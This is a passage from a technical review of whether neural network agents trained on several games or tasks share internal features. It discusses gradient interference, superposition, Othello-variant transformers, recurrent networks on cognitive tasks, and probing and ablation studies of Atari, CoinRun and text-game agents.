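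Sharing can also reduce the amount of data each task needs. In *Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, D'Eramo, Tateo and colleagues (2024) studied networks in which each task has its own input and output blocks, with common layers between them. They derived an upper limit on the average error after training on T tasks with *n* samples each. Under their assumptions, the part of the limit due to learning the common layers shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nT), so it approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. The parts due to the separate blocks depend on *n* and do not shrink as tasks are added. The common layers may also have to grow as tasks are added, which raises another part of the limit.

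D'Eramo and colleagues trained one network on five simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. It learned three of them better and more stably than networks trained on one problem each. They also trained a network on four of the problems and copied its shared layers into a new network for the fifth, a swinging two-link arm called Acrobot. Keeping the copied layers fixed sped up early learning, but the gains soon stopped. The best results came from keeping them fixed for ten epochs and then letting them change, which suggests that the copied layers were useful for the new problem but incomplete.

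These results do not show that the features themselves were shared. The mathematical limit depends on the range of functions the common layers could learn, not on which features the trained network uses for each task, so it would also hold if those layers contained a separate block of features for each task.

### Interference between tasks

The learning-speed argument depends on the games pushing the common weights in compatible directions. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients of the errors in two games, which point in the directions in weight space where each error rises fastest. A small training step of size η for the first game changes the error in the second by about −η *g*₁·*g*₂. Training on one game therefore reduces the error in the other if the dot product is positive and increases it if the gradients conflict, meaning that the dot product is negative.

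Suppose the driving game and the maze use one output layer. When the car approaches the truck, training should weaken the link from "contact is near" to the "up" button, which accelerates the car. When the figure in the maze is walking east towards a wall and the only opening is to the north, training should strengthen the same link. The network could resolve this conflict with a separate contact detector for each game. It could also keep one detector and combine its output in a later layer with information about which game is being played. So a conflict over buttons is a reason to expect private features near the output, but it does not rule out a shared detector in an earlier layer.

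In *Shared-unique Features and Task-aware Prioritized Sampling on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2024) report that networks trained separately for each of ten robot-arm tasks succeeded 80.6 percent of the time on average. A single network trained on all ten, with a label for the task, succeeded 56.7 percent of the time. PCGrad, which alters the gradients to remove conflicts between tasks, raised this to 59.4 percent. The gain of 2.7 points is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 7.5 points without PCGrad and 8.9 with it. Training on all the tasks together clearly hurt performance here, but conflicting gradients, at least as PCGrad handles them, seem to explain little of the harm.

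Lin and colleagues' own method reached 88.5 percent. One part extracts common features, another extracts features unique to each task, and an added training term pushes the unique features of different tasks apart. The method also trains more on tasks with poor results, so the overall score does not show how much the separation contributed. Because the designers imposed the separation, the result also does not show whether an ordinary network would develop it. In *Attentive Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bräm, Brunner and colleagues (2019) describe an agent that learns more of this separation itself. An attention network groups the agent's knowledge into sub-networks state by state, so two games could use the same sub-network in some situations and different ones in others.

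Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied another kind of interference, which arises when a network performs two tasks at once. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, found that shared representations speed up learning but limit how many tasks a network can perform simultaneously. According to *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), even modest sharing strongly limits this number.

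Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, tested the idea with a simulated drone that received a GPS position and a camera image. It had to name either a location or an object from either input, which makes four tasks. Suppose the drone has to name the location from the GPS position and the object from the image at the same time. If each input has one representation that serves both outputs, the GPS signal also reaches the object output and the image also reaches the location output, so the two answers interfere. Separate representations for each task prevent this but take longer to learn.

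When Ravi and colleagues increased the overlap between the units available to each task, the network learned faster but made more errors when performing tasks simultaneously. They then let the network learn its own task connections, starting from highly shared ones, and varied how much of the training involved two tasks at once. More training on two tasks at once led to slower learning and less similar representations, especially in later layers.

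This argument for separation does not apply to an agent that plays one game at a time. A paddle frame and a maze frame may be in the same training batch, but the network processes each in its own forward pass, so their activations never mix. Ravi and colleagues state that training on one task at a time puts no pressure on the network to separate its representations and generally leads to shared ones. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) also treats the best balance as dependent on what the environment requires. If the agent never has to play two games at once, the work on multitasking gives a reason to expect sharing between them. Pressure to separate could still arise within a game, for instance if the driver has to avoid the truck and watch for a turning at the same time.

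### Superposition and the cost of private copies

Superposition weakens the argument that a narrow network must share features because it has no room for copies. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a small network that compresses a list of *n* features, *x*, into *m* dimensions as *h* = *Wx*, then computes an approximation of the original list, *x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*). Column *W*ᵢ is the direction that represents feature *i*, and *I*ᵢ is the importance of recovering that feature accurately.

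Without the ReLU, the error to be minimised has roughly this form:

L ~ ∑ᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + ∑ᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second measures interference between features whose directions are not perpendicular, and this interference outweighs the gain from storing more than *m* features. The ReLU changes this when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If only one feature is active, a negative overlap with another adds no error, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero. With two dimensions and five features that were always active, the network represented only the two most important features. When each feature was inactive 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

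How a network arranges features also depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their network tended to give features that occur together perpendicular directions and features that never occur together opposite directions. In one experiment, they gave a network with ten dimensions two sets of ten features, and the features in each set were always active or inactive together. The network made the directions within each set nearly perpendicular and used the same ten dimensions for both sets. An agent that needs ten features for each of two games could store them in the same way.

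Suppose each of the invented agent's three games needs 20 features, 8 of which do the same job in all three games. The agent has 8 + 3 × 12 = 44 distinct features if it shares those 8, and 3 × 20 = 60 if it keeps a separate copy for each game. A layer that gave every feature its own perpendicular direction would therefore need 44 dimensions with sharing and 60 without.

However, the agent plays only one game at a time, so at most 20 of these features are in use on any frame. The network could fit the paddle game's 20 features into a 20-dimensional space and reuse that space for the driving game and the maze. This space has room for either shared features or private copies. With sharing, 8 directions would keep their meaning in every game and 12 would change meaning, while with private copies all 20 could change. Limited width therefore does not by itself force the network to share.

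When games reuse a direction for different features, later layers need a way to distinguish the games. With two games, the network could represent the second game's features in the opposite directions and use the ReLU to remove negative values. A third game has no opposite direction left, so the network needs another signal to separate its features. For example, a pattern that is constant within each game could occupy a few additional dimensions and suppress the maze's readout units while the agent is driving.

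The toy model leaves out one of the main reasons to share features. It is trained to recover every listed feature separately, so if "truck near" and "wall near" are both on the list, merging them counts as an error. A game agent does not have to keep them separate, and if both features call for the same later computation, merging them may lose nothing and speed up learning. Even if separate copies reuse dimensions, the network must still compute each copy, and each copy still learns from only one game's data. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

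The network may drop some features if a layer is too narrow even for one game. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies this in a version of the toy model where all features are equally important. It estimates the number of represented features by applying the participation ratio, the measure behind the spread score above, to the lengths of the features' direction vectors. The best solution may represent all the features or leave some out, depending on the width and the data. In a game agent, a feature that helps in all three games reduces the error on more frames than a feature that helps in one, so the network should be more likely to keep it. A very narrow network could then contain a higher proportion of shared features only because it had lost private ones, and it would probably play worse.

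### Predictions and what would refute them

Together, these models predict how sharing changes with network width, the similarity of the environments, the controls and layer depth. Most of these predictions are easier to test in small networks, such as recurrent networks trained on many simple tasks, than in full game agents.

If the superposition argument is right, narrower layers should reuse more directions for unrelated jobs, while parallel copies of the same job need not merge. A researcher could test this by training agents with layers of 80, 60, 44 and 20 units on three games built to match the example, and keeping only the agents that play equally well. The argument would be wrong about these agents if copies steadily merged into shared functional features as the layers narrowed and few directions took on unrelated jobs. If the race argument is right, wide networks should still share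 features when their initial weights are small. Parallel copies of an identical job in such a network would count against this argument, provided the network could easily bring both inputs to the same weights. The researcher should vary width and initial weights separately, because very wide networks with large initial weights barely change their features during training.

Two games should share features mainly when they require similar computation. Games with the same rules but different graphics should therefore share more contact features than games with the same graphics but different rules, at least beyond the first few layers. The opposite result would suggest that visual resemblance drives sharing. If two games look alike, but touching a red square wins points in one and ends the other, the network could share a detector for red squares but would need to separate the responses. A network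 that played both games well with one unchanged "avoid contact" feature would refute this prediction, although it is hard to see how a network could do so.

Common controls should increase sharing in the late layers if each button has the same meaning in every game. To test this, a researcher could train one agent with consistent buttons and another with the buttons in a different order in each game, giving both agents a single output layer. If the two agents had equally many shared functional features just before the output, controls would matter less than the conflict argument implies. A closer test of the race theory would train every screen with several sets of controls, so that the agent sometimes drives with the maze's buttons. As training covers more combinations of screen and controls, sharing in the middle layers should increase and the agent should begin to succeed with combinations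 it has never tried. If the agent mastered the trained combinations but sharing did not increase, that would be evidence against the race theory for agents of that kind.

How deep in the network features stay shared should depend on the output layers. The first layers may share simple visual features such as edges, but the games look different, so these layers must process different images before the network can detect anything like "contact is near". Shared functional features should therefore be most common after those layers. If each game has its own output layer, sharing can continue up to the last common layer. If the games use one output layer but give the buttons different meanings, the network has to translate actions into buttons before that layer, so the last few layers should contain more private features. If private features increased just as much before separate output layers,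 conflict over buttons would not be the cause.

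## Controlled experiments on small networks with known tasks

### Board features in several versions of Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs are flipped to that player's colour. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, can learn to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves without seeing a board. Previous work found that linear probes could read the contents of each square from such a network's activations, and that changing the activations along the probes' directions changed the moves it predicted. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two versions of the game to test whether it would represent the board the same way in both.

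One version, NoMidFlip, has the same opening position and placement rules as the standard game (Classic), but flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. DelFlank, which differs more from Classic, starts from a more open position, lets players place a disc next to any of their own, and removes trapped discs from the board.

Each network had eight layers of 512 dimensions and learned from 40 million games of random legal moves, half from each version. The games were not labelled by version, so the network had to infer it from the moves. Every network scored above 0.98 on both versions it was trained on, on a scale where 0 is a uniform guess and 1 is a perfect forecast.

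Chawla and colleagues trained separate probes for each version at every layer to detect whether a square held the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or nothing. They then compared the probe directions for the same square across versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was about 0.95 between Classic and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 between Classic and DelFlank. Rotating one set of probes to fit the other raised the similarity between Classic and DelFlank above 0.90 in most layers. This increase is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because a rotation in 512 dimensions is so flexible that even shuffled probes reached 0.68.

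Chawla and colleagues next tested steering. They added the direction for a feature such as "this square is empty" to the activations and counted how often the predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. Directions from the other version worked nearly as well as the version's own, even between Classic and DelFlank. This is good evidence for shared functional features, at least between Classic and NoMidFlip. The DelFlank result is weaker because its directions have a similarity of 0.67 with the Classic ones, so about two thirds of a push along a Classic direction also lies along the DelFlank one. The researchers also pushed hard at all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary. A small push at one layer would better distinguish a fully shared direction from a partly shared one.

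### Where the versions part

Many openings are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but leave different boards, so a network with only one picture of the board could not predict the next move well. If *s* is the list of moves so far, the best forecast for the next move *x* is

P(x | s) = ∑_g P(g | s) · L_g(x) / N_g

Here P(g | s) is the probability that the moves came from version *g*, L_g(x) is 1 if *x* is legal in that version and 0 otherwise, and N_g is the number of legal moves. The network therefore needs some information about both boards and about which version is more likely.

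Chawla and colleagues found that the directions for the two versions differed most on the squares where the versions most often disagree. The frequency of disagreement accounted for 35 percent of the variation in similarity at layer 5, 73 percent at layer 6 and 95 percent at layer 8. The directions for "empty" were almost identical, because in both versions a square that has been filled stays filled.

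Information about the version also appears midway through the network. In layers 1 to 4, a probe for the version did no better than one given only the raw list of moves, but in layers 5 to 8 it was about 90 percent accurate. Chawla and colleagues traced most of this signal to one block of layer 4, whose output was large on squares where the versions disagree and close to zero elsewhere. In layer 5, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the list) then made the signal available to later layers.

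To test whether the network uses this circuit, they steered it on openings that were legal in both versions. Before steering, moves legal only in Classic received 0.48 of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one version. This share fell to 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip and rose to 0.68 when they steered towards Classic. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect. The circuit therefore influences which rules the network applies, although steering towards NoMidFlip had a larger effect than steering towards Classic.

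Removing the circuit barely affected overall performance, with the probability on legal moves falling from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong version rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A researcher who looked only at the total score could easily have concluded that the circuit was unimportant.

The Classic and NoMidFlip network thus has roughly the structure that the theory described as an alternative to separate detectors, in which the games share features for most of the state and a later step combines these features with information about which game is being played. Although the games conflict, the network did not learn two complete sets of board features.

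The split comes earlier with DelFlank. Random DelFlank games soon include a move that Classic forbids. Of 20 million games, only about 19,500 should still be legal in both versions at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On longer sequences that are legal in both versions, probes at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99 percent accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67 percent. Pushing the network towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77 percent and made the predicted moves follow DelFlank's rules more closely. The same push at layer 5 had almost no effect on the moves.

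Most video games resemble this second case because they are easy to tell apart from the start. A multi-environment agent may therefore identify the game in its first few layers. This need not prevent it from sharing features across games, since the Classic directions could still steer the network on DelFlank boards.

Chawla and colleagues used one architecture, trained each network once, and always mixed two games in equal amounts. The networks learned to predict random legal moves, so their training did not reward winning. The results concern features that represent the state of the board, and a network trained for reward might represent threats and plans differently.

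### Features of an agent that infers the rule

The Game of Hidden Rules involves reward. The agent sees a board of coloured shapes, moves them one at a time into four buckets, and learns only whether the game accepts each move. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on two hidden rules, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Each rule assigns every shape to a bucket, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. Triangles, for example, belong in bucket 3 under the first rule and bucket 2 under the second.

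The agent is never told which rule applies, so its first move is a guess. If the game rejects that move, the other rule must apply. A perfect agent would therefore average half a mistake per game, or 0.056 mistakes per object on a board of nine. In the games Tan and colleagues describe, the trained agent follows this strategy, trying its preferred rule first and switching after a rejection.

They trained an SAE on the activations from which the agent chooses its moves and looked for features that matched a shape or a bucket. A feature qualified for "triangle", for example, if the agent had chosen a triangle on at least 80 percent of the decisions where the feature was active. On average, at least one qualifying feature was active on 78.5 percent of the decisions involving a given shape and on every decision involving a given bucket. The bucket result is partly an artefact of pooling many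 features, which also adds up their false alarms. When any of a bucket's qualifying features was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51 percent of the time. They also trained the SAE to predict the agent's action scores, which favours features tied to the chosen bucket.

In one example game under the first rule, the agent puts a triangle into bucket 2, and the game rejects the move. The features for "triangle" and "bucket 2" are active on that move. The agent then puts the triangle into bucket 3, and the features for "triangle" and "bucket 3" are active. The same groups of shape features are active under the second rule. The shape features seem to be shared across the rules, with their link to the buckets depending on the inferred rule.

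However, Tan and colleagues plot only the highest activation in each group. The plot would look the same whether the network used one shared triangle feature under both rules or a separate copy under each.

An apparently environment-specific feature is just as ambiguous. One SAE feature was active when the agent successfully put squares into bucket 2, which is correct only under the first rule. The feature could belong to a computation specific to that rule, or it could represent the move in general and be inactive under the second rule only because an agent that has identified that rule has no reason to make the move. The study reports no ablation or steering, so its shared and environment-specific features are only candidates. A follow-up could plot each triangle feature separately for the two rules, then remove it and check whether the agent misplaces triangles under both.

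### The same game in different symbols

A network trained on different versions of a game can benefit from separate features for each. Writing one game in two sets of symbols removes that benefit, because the rules and the best responses are identical. Chawla and colleagues did this with Iago, a version of Othello that keeps Classic's rules but scrambles which symbol stands for which square. The symbol for a corner in Classic might stand for a square near the centre in Iago.

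The Classic and Iago probes for the same square had a similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes. Chawla and colleagues then estimated a single rotation for the whole network from pairs of matching games. They gave the network a Classic game, rotated its activations at one layer, and checked whether it predicted the corresponding Iago moves. Its predictions were almost perfect when they rotated the activations at any one of the first seven layers. Without the rotation, its predictions were much worse than uniform guessing.

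Chawla and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared abstract structure, and the relations among the squares do seem to be the same in both games. But a direction that means "this square holds my disc" in Classic is nearly perpendicular to the one that means the same in Iago, so by the definitions used here the features are closer to parallel copies than to shared features. A probe moved from one game to the other without the rotation would probably fail, and a researcher who tried only that would miss the correspondence.

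The two games use the same 64 symbols for squares, so another possible reading is that the network has features that mean "the square with this symbol holds my disc". These features could have the same directions in both games, but the published comparison would pair them wrongly because it matches squares by their place on the board. Matching the probes by symbol as well would test this.

Chawla and colleagues also cite mOthello, an earlier experiment that trained networks on Othello in several artificial "languages" with the same rules. The networks' representations aligned across languages only when the languages shared some symbols. A network may therefore need some overlap in its inputs, as well as identical rules, to develop shared representations.

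The comparison is less controlled in language models. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three small language models on tic-tac-toe. They tested the models on boards described in words and on boards drawn with keyboard characters (ASCII). The best model's accuracy was 73 percent on the boards described in words and 44 percent on the drawn ones. Replacing X and O with other characters lowered accuracy much less.

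Nagar and Tan also compared features between worded and drawn boards by passing the models' activations through SAEs and plotting each board as a point on a two-dimensional map. The original model's map separated positions by whose turn it was when the boards were worded, but not when they were drawn. The model might have a turn feature only for worded boards, which would fit the drop in accuracy.

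The map is weak evidence for this because it shows only the most prominent differences between activations. During training on the worded boards, the turn pattern at layer 12 became about 17 times weaker by the statistic Nagar and Tan used, but a probe in the middle of the network predicted whose turn it was with perfect accuracy before and after training. A turn feature could also be present for the drawn boards without showing on the map. The SAEs were trained on general web text, so they may have had few features suited to small drawings of a grid. Training a turn probe on one form and testing it on the other would be more informative.

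The features that dominated the map also seem not to determine the move. Nagar and Tan took pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the model's activations on one board into its run on the other. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model's answer to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Shifting the middle-layer activations along the turn direction did not change the answer. If copying layer 25 activations from a board described in words into a run on a drawn board also switched the answer to the other board's best move, that would be much better evidence of shared features than any resemblance between the maps.

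### Computations reused across cognitive tasks

Recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves over time, allow a comparison across many more tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) trained such networks on 15 tasks that neuroscientists commonly give to people and animals. In each task, the network receives directions on a circle through one or both of two input channels (called modalities), a signal to wait or respond, and a label for the task. It usually has to answer with a direction. Some tasks require it to remember a direction, others to point the opposite way, compare two stimuli or sort them into categories.

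The activations *h* change over time according to

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b + ξ)

where *u* is the input, *W*_rec and *W*_in are the recurrent and input weights, *b* is a constant, ξ is noise, and σ is a function applied to each unit. While the input stays constant, the activations tend to move in fixed patterns. A fixed point is a state in which they stop changing. Nearby states move towards a stable fixed point and away from an unstable one. A dynamical motif is the pattern of movement around a set of fixed points that carries out some computation, such as storing a direction.

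The MemoryPro task shows how this works. The network sees a direction, waits after it disappears, and then has to point in that direction.

1. Before the direction appears, the activations settle near a central fixed point.
2. The direction changes the input, and the activations move towards a fixed point that depends on it.
3. When the direction disappears, the activations move to a ring of stable fixed points. Their place on the ring stores the direction.
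4. When the signal to wait goes off, the ring rotates in activation space. It had been perpendicular to the output weights, so it produced no response, and now it lines up with them and the network points.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two periods or tasks use the same motif by blending the two inputs, (1 − α)*u*₁ + α*u*₂, and following the fixed points as α rose from 0 to 1 in small steps. They counted the motif as shared if the relevant fixed points moved smoothly without disappearing or changing stability.

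One network was trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. In MemoryAnti, the correct answer is the opposite of the direction shown. While the direction was visible, the network had separate stable fixed points for the two tasks. After the direction disappeared, it used the same ring of fixed points for both. The computation that reverses the direction was therefore specific to one task, while the memory was shared.

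The pattern was similar in the networks trained on all 15 tasks. Tasks that require remembering a direction shared a ring, and two tasks that require remembering a category shared a pair of fixed points. Three tasks each had a period when the network's activity did not group with that of any other task. Two of these required the network to judge whether successive stimuli matched. Mostly the same tasks stood apart when Driscoll and colleagues changed the network's design.

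They then silenced groups of units. Silencing a group active during delayed responses harmed only tasks with such responses. In the memory tasks, the earlier stages were almost unaffected, but the ring no longer rotated into line with the output. Silencing another group disrupted tasks that require the opposite direction and hardly changed the fixed points for other tasks. These results satisfy the ablation test better than a drop in total score would, because they show which step failed. However, the groups do not correspond exactly to motifs, and the researchers had to silence two groups together for two of the memory motifs.

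An earlier network, on which Driscoll and colleagues based their design, had both private and shared parts. It had 256 units and learned 20 tasks. In two of them, it had to base its decision on one modality and ignore the other. Silencing one group of units made the network fail only when the first modality mattered, and silencing a second group did the same for the second modality. Silencing a third group harmed all the decision tasks tested. The network processed the two inputs separately and then used common units to decide.

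Whether such groups are visible depends on the network's activation function, the σ in the equation. In 256 versions of the earlier network, most of those whose units could take only positive values with no upper limit formed more than five groups. Most of those whose units had an upper limit formed only two, the minimum the method allowed. Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings in networks whose units could be positive or negative, but these lay along combinations of units, so a search of single units would have missed them. The units for the two modality tasks were also much less separate when the earlier network learned its tasks one after another, with a method that protected old tasks from being forgotten.

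Driscoll and colleagues trained networks almost ten times larger, without noise, and still found shared motifs. This supports the prediction that sharing does not depend on a shortage of units, but it does not show that a large network would find common structure in any set of tasks. These tasks were variations on a few operations, with common inputs and outputs, so data from each task could already reach the same weights, unlike in the addition experiment of Csordás and colleagues.

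Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether a new task could reuse old motifs. They trained networks on some of the tasks, froze the recurrent weights, and then trained only the weights from the MemoryAnti task label so that the networks could learn that task. Networks that had learned just two tasks, one that required reversing a direction and one that required remembering a direction, did about as well as those that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to reverse a direction were slower and less reliable. The networks could therefore reuse the memory and reversal motifs for a task their recurrent weights had not been trained on.

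Shared motifs differ slightly from shared functional features. A ring can change position in activation space between tasks and still count as shared, so a probe that reads a remembered direction in one task might fail in another. The blending test also relies on mixed inputs that the networks never received in training. If the fixed points jump at some value of α, another path between the two inputs might still connect them smoothly, so the test is better at finding sharing than at ruling it out.

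### Varied levels and interpretable features

These comparisons all require features that a researcher can recognise, and an agent's training levels may affect whether it has any. The evidence comes from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on the game for about two billion time steps. They found features in the third layer for saws, coins, enemies and platform edges.

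Some of these features affected play. When the researchers edited the weights to block the saw feature, the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, and other causes of failure hardly changed. But making the saws invisible raised that share to 32.2 percent, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

The researchers then trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels. For each agent, two of the researchers independently judged whether each of eight features focused consistently on the same objects and affected the agent's estimate of success in a sensible way. The table gives averages over the two agents trained on each number of levels, and the last column also averages over both judges.

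| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Every agent completed more than 99 percent of its training levels, so performance in training did not reveal the difference. An agent trained on few levels can memorise details such as how long each level takes, while one trained on many does better to recognise the objects that matter in all of them. The proposed explanation, called the diversity hypothesis, is that an agent will usually develop interpretable features for some aspect of a game, such as its objects, when training varies that aspect enough, and not otherwise. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but not their appearance or the rules, and the interpretable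 features were indeed for objects.

The paper calls the hypothesis highly unproven. The judgements were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had been trained on. For the agents trained on 100 levels, individual ratings ranged from 3.75 to 52.5 percent.

The experiment also used only one game. An agent trained on thousands of levels of three games sees great variety within each game but only three sets of rules. Under the hypothesis, we would expect such an agent to have recognisable features for the objects in each game, but we would have less reason to expect a recognisable "contact is near" feature shared by all three. Testing this would require varying the number of games separately from the number of levels in each.

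## Comparisons of activations and weights in multi-game and multi-task agents

### Inside agents that play distinct games

No known study of Multi-Game Decision Transformer, Gato or their successors causally tests individual features in every game, although the literature is large enough that one may exist. The closest case is the networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two versions of Othello. Tan and colleagues studied two hidden rules within a single environment.

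Mixture-of-experts agents would be convenient for comparing which parts of a network each game uses. These networks contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them, so a researcher could count how often each game uses each expert. The counts would measure only activity, not function, since two games might use the same expert for different functions or different experts for the same function.

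Luo and colleagues name SIMA, SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen as later agents that use one policy across many games. They suggest that, with shared weights, skill with the interface transfers more broadly than knowledge of particular worlds. This claim is about the agents' abilities, not their internal features.

Lee and colleagues plotted which patches of the screen the attention heads in their 41-game Atari agent drew on when predicting the next action. In various games, they found heads that consistently attended to the player's character, the space it could move into, other objects and parts of the scenery. If the same head follows the bar in a paddle game, the car in a driving game and the figure in a maze, it would be a good candidate for a shared feature representing the player's position.

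The maps show selected heads and layers, and the accompanying text does not say whether the same head attends to the player in every game. Attention also shows only where a head takes information from. A researcher could test a candidate head by measuring how much of its attention falls on the player in each of the 41 games, then disabling it and checking whether the agent loses track of the player in all of them.

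### The ten-game Atari network and its map

The oldest relevant evidence comes from the ten-game network of Rusu and colleagues. They first trained a separate teacher network for each game with deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. They then trained one student to imitate all ten teachers. On each frame, the student's outputs *q*ˢ had to match the teacher's outputs *q*ᵀ by minimising

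∑ₐ softmax(*q*ᵀ/τ)ₐ ln [softmax(*q*ᵀ/τ)ₐ / softmax(*q*ˢ)ₐ]

The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities over actions *a*. With τ = 0.01, it puts most of the probability on the actions with the highest teacher outputs. The loss compares only outputs, so it does not specify whether the student should use the same features for different games.

The student had four times as many weights as a single teacher. Its shared layers ended in 1,500 units, and each game had its own 128-unit layer and output layer after that. It reached 89.3 percent of the teachers' scores on average (geometric mean). When Rusu and colleagues trained a ten-game network directly by Q-learning, it did no better than chance on most of the games.

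The scores give little evidence that learning some games helped the student in others. The ten-game student outscored its teachers in some games, reaching 154.7 percent of the teacher's score in Seaquest and 132.9 percent in Q\*bert. But students that each imitated only one teacher, with about a quarter of a teacher's weights, made similar gains, reaching 142.7 percent in Seaquest and 129.6 percent in Q\*bert. In Space Invaders, the one-game student reached 78.6 percent and the ten-game student only 31.8 percent.

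Rusu and colleagues also plotted the student's activations with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a flat map. It gives each pair of frames a number *p*ᵢⱼ that is high if their activations are close, and a number *q*ᵢⱼ that is high if their points on the map are close. It then moves the points on the map to minimise ∑*p*ᵢⱼ ln(*p*ᵢⱼ/*q*ᵢⱼ), which mainly keeps close neighbours together, so the distances between well-separated clusters mean little.

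The map of the first layer suggested that each game had its own low-level statistics, which may only reflect how different the screens look. At the last common layer, Rusu and colleagues describe the activations as "still game-specific", with more variation within each game. They think this variation probably reflects the outputs. It is hard to judge from the map, because the mapping method scales distances to the local density of points, which tends to make tight and loose clusters look similarly spread out.

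Separate clusters do not rule out shared features. Suppose the activations on a frame are

*h* = *m*₍game₎ + *s* *d*

where *m*₍game₎ is a constant pattern for the game, *d* is a "contact is near" direction of length one, and *s* rises from 0 to 1 as contact approaches. Suppose also that the constant patterns for the driving game and the maze are 10 units apart and perpendicular to *d*. Two driving frames are then at most 1 unit apart, while any driving frame is at least 10 units from any maze frame. The map would show two separate clusters, even though the contact feature has exactly the same direction in both games, and a probe trained in the driving game would work perfectly in the maze.

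Subtracting each game's average before drawing the map would remove *m*₍game₎ and bring the clusters together. The opposite error is also possible, because two games could overlap on the map just from having equally bright frames. Probing for a specific property is more informative than either map.

### One position decoder for many arenas

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used such a probe on an agent that forages for food and water while avoiding predators. Each episode takes place in a newly generated arena of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, and a recurrent layer of 512 units gives it memory.

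A single linear decoder was fitted to the memory's activations across many arenas, using the first three quarters of each episode, and tested on the last quarter. It estimated the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance, including its position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The same position code therefore seems to work in arenas with different lakes, obstacles and food.

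A decoder fitted to several environments at once can also succeed when the agent represents the feature separately in each one. If direction *d*₁ tracks position only in the first environment and *d*₂ only in the second, a decoder that adds the two readings works in both. Separate representations are unlikely here because the test arenas were new to the agent, so it had no chance to learn one for each. They would be a serious possibility in an agent trained on three fixed games, and the researcher would have to check for them by fitting the decoder on two games and testing it on the third.

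The arenas all had the same size and orientation, and the agent always started in the centre, so "twenty squares north of the start" meant the same thing in each of them, whereas a paddle game and a maze share no such coordinates. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the consistency between arenas probably explains why one decoder was enough.

The training method also encouraged a common code. An extra output was trained to predict the agent's position in every arena, and the agent learned from the prediction errors. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without this output, the decoder did no better than chance. Those agents also performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones, which suggests that the position code was useful for more than predicting position. The result shows that an agent can have one position code across many arenas when it is trained to predict its position,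 but not that reward alone would produce one.

### Sensitivity by layer in text games

Another comparison measures how strongly each layer responds to small changes in its input. In *Language Expansion In Text-Based Games*, Ansari, Sagar and colleagues (2018) applied it to a network that played three text games set in a four-room house. The network reads a description of the current room and a task, then chooses a command such as "eat pizza" or "go west". It learned by imitating a separate teacher for each game. Two of the games had the same room layout and the third had a different one. The games shared the network's text-reading layers, which were followed by separate outputs for the action and the object.

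Ansari and colleagues compared the Jacobians of several layers between two games with different arrangements. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. For each game, they averaged each layer's Jacobian over 100 states, rescaled its entries to the range 0 to 255, and measured the average difference between the games.

| Part of the network | Difference with 50 common units | Difference with 100 common units |
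|---|---|---|
| Common layer | 23.58 | 23.11 |
| Separate action outputs | 138.02 | 123.56 |
| Separate object outputs | 124.43 | 129.53 |

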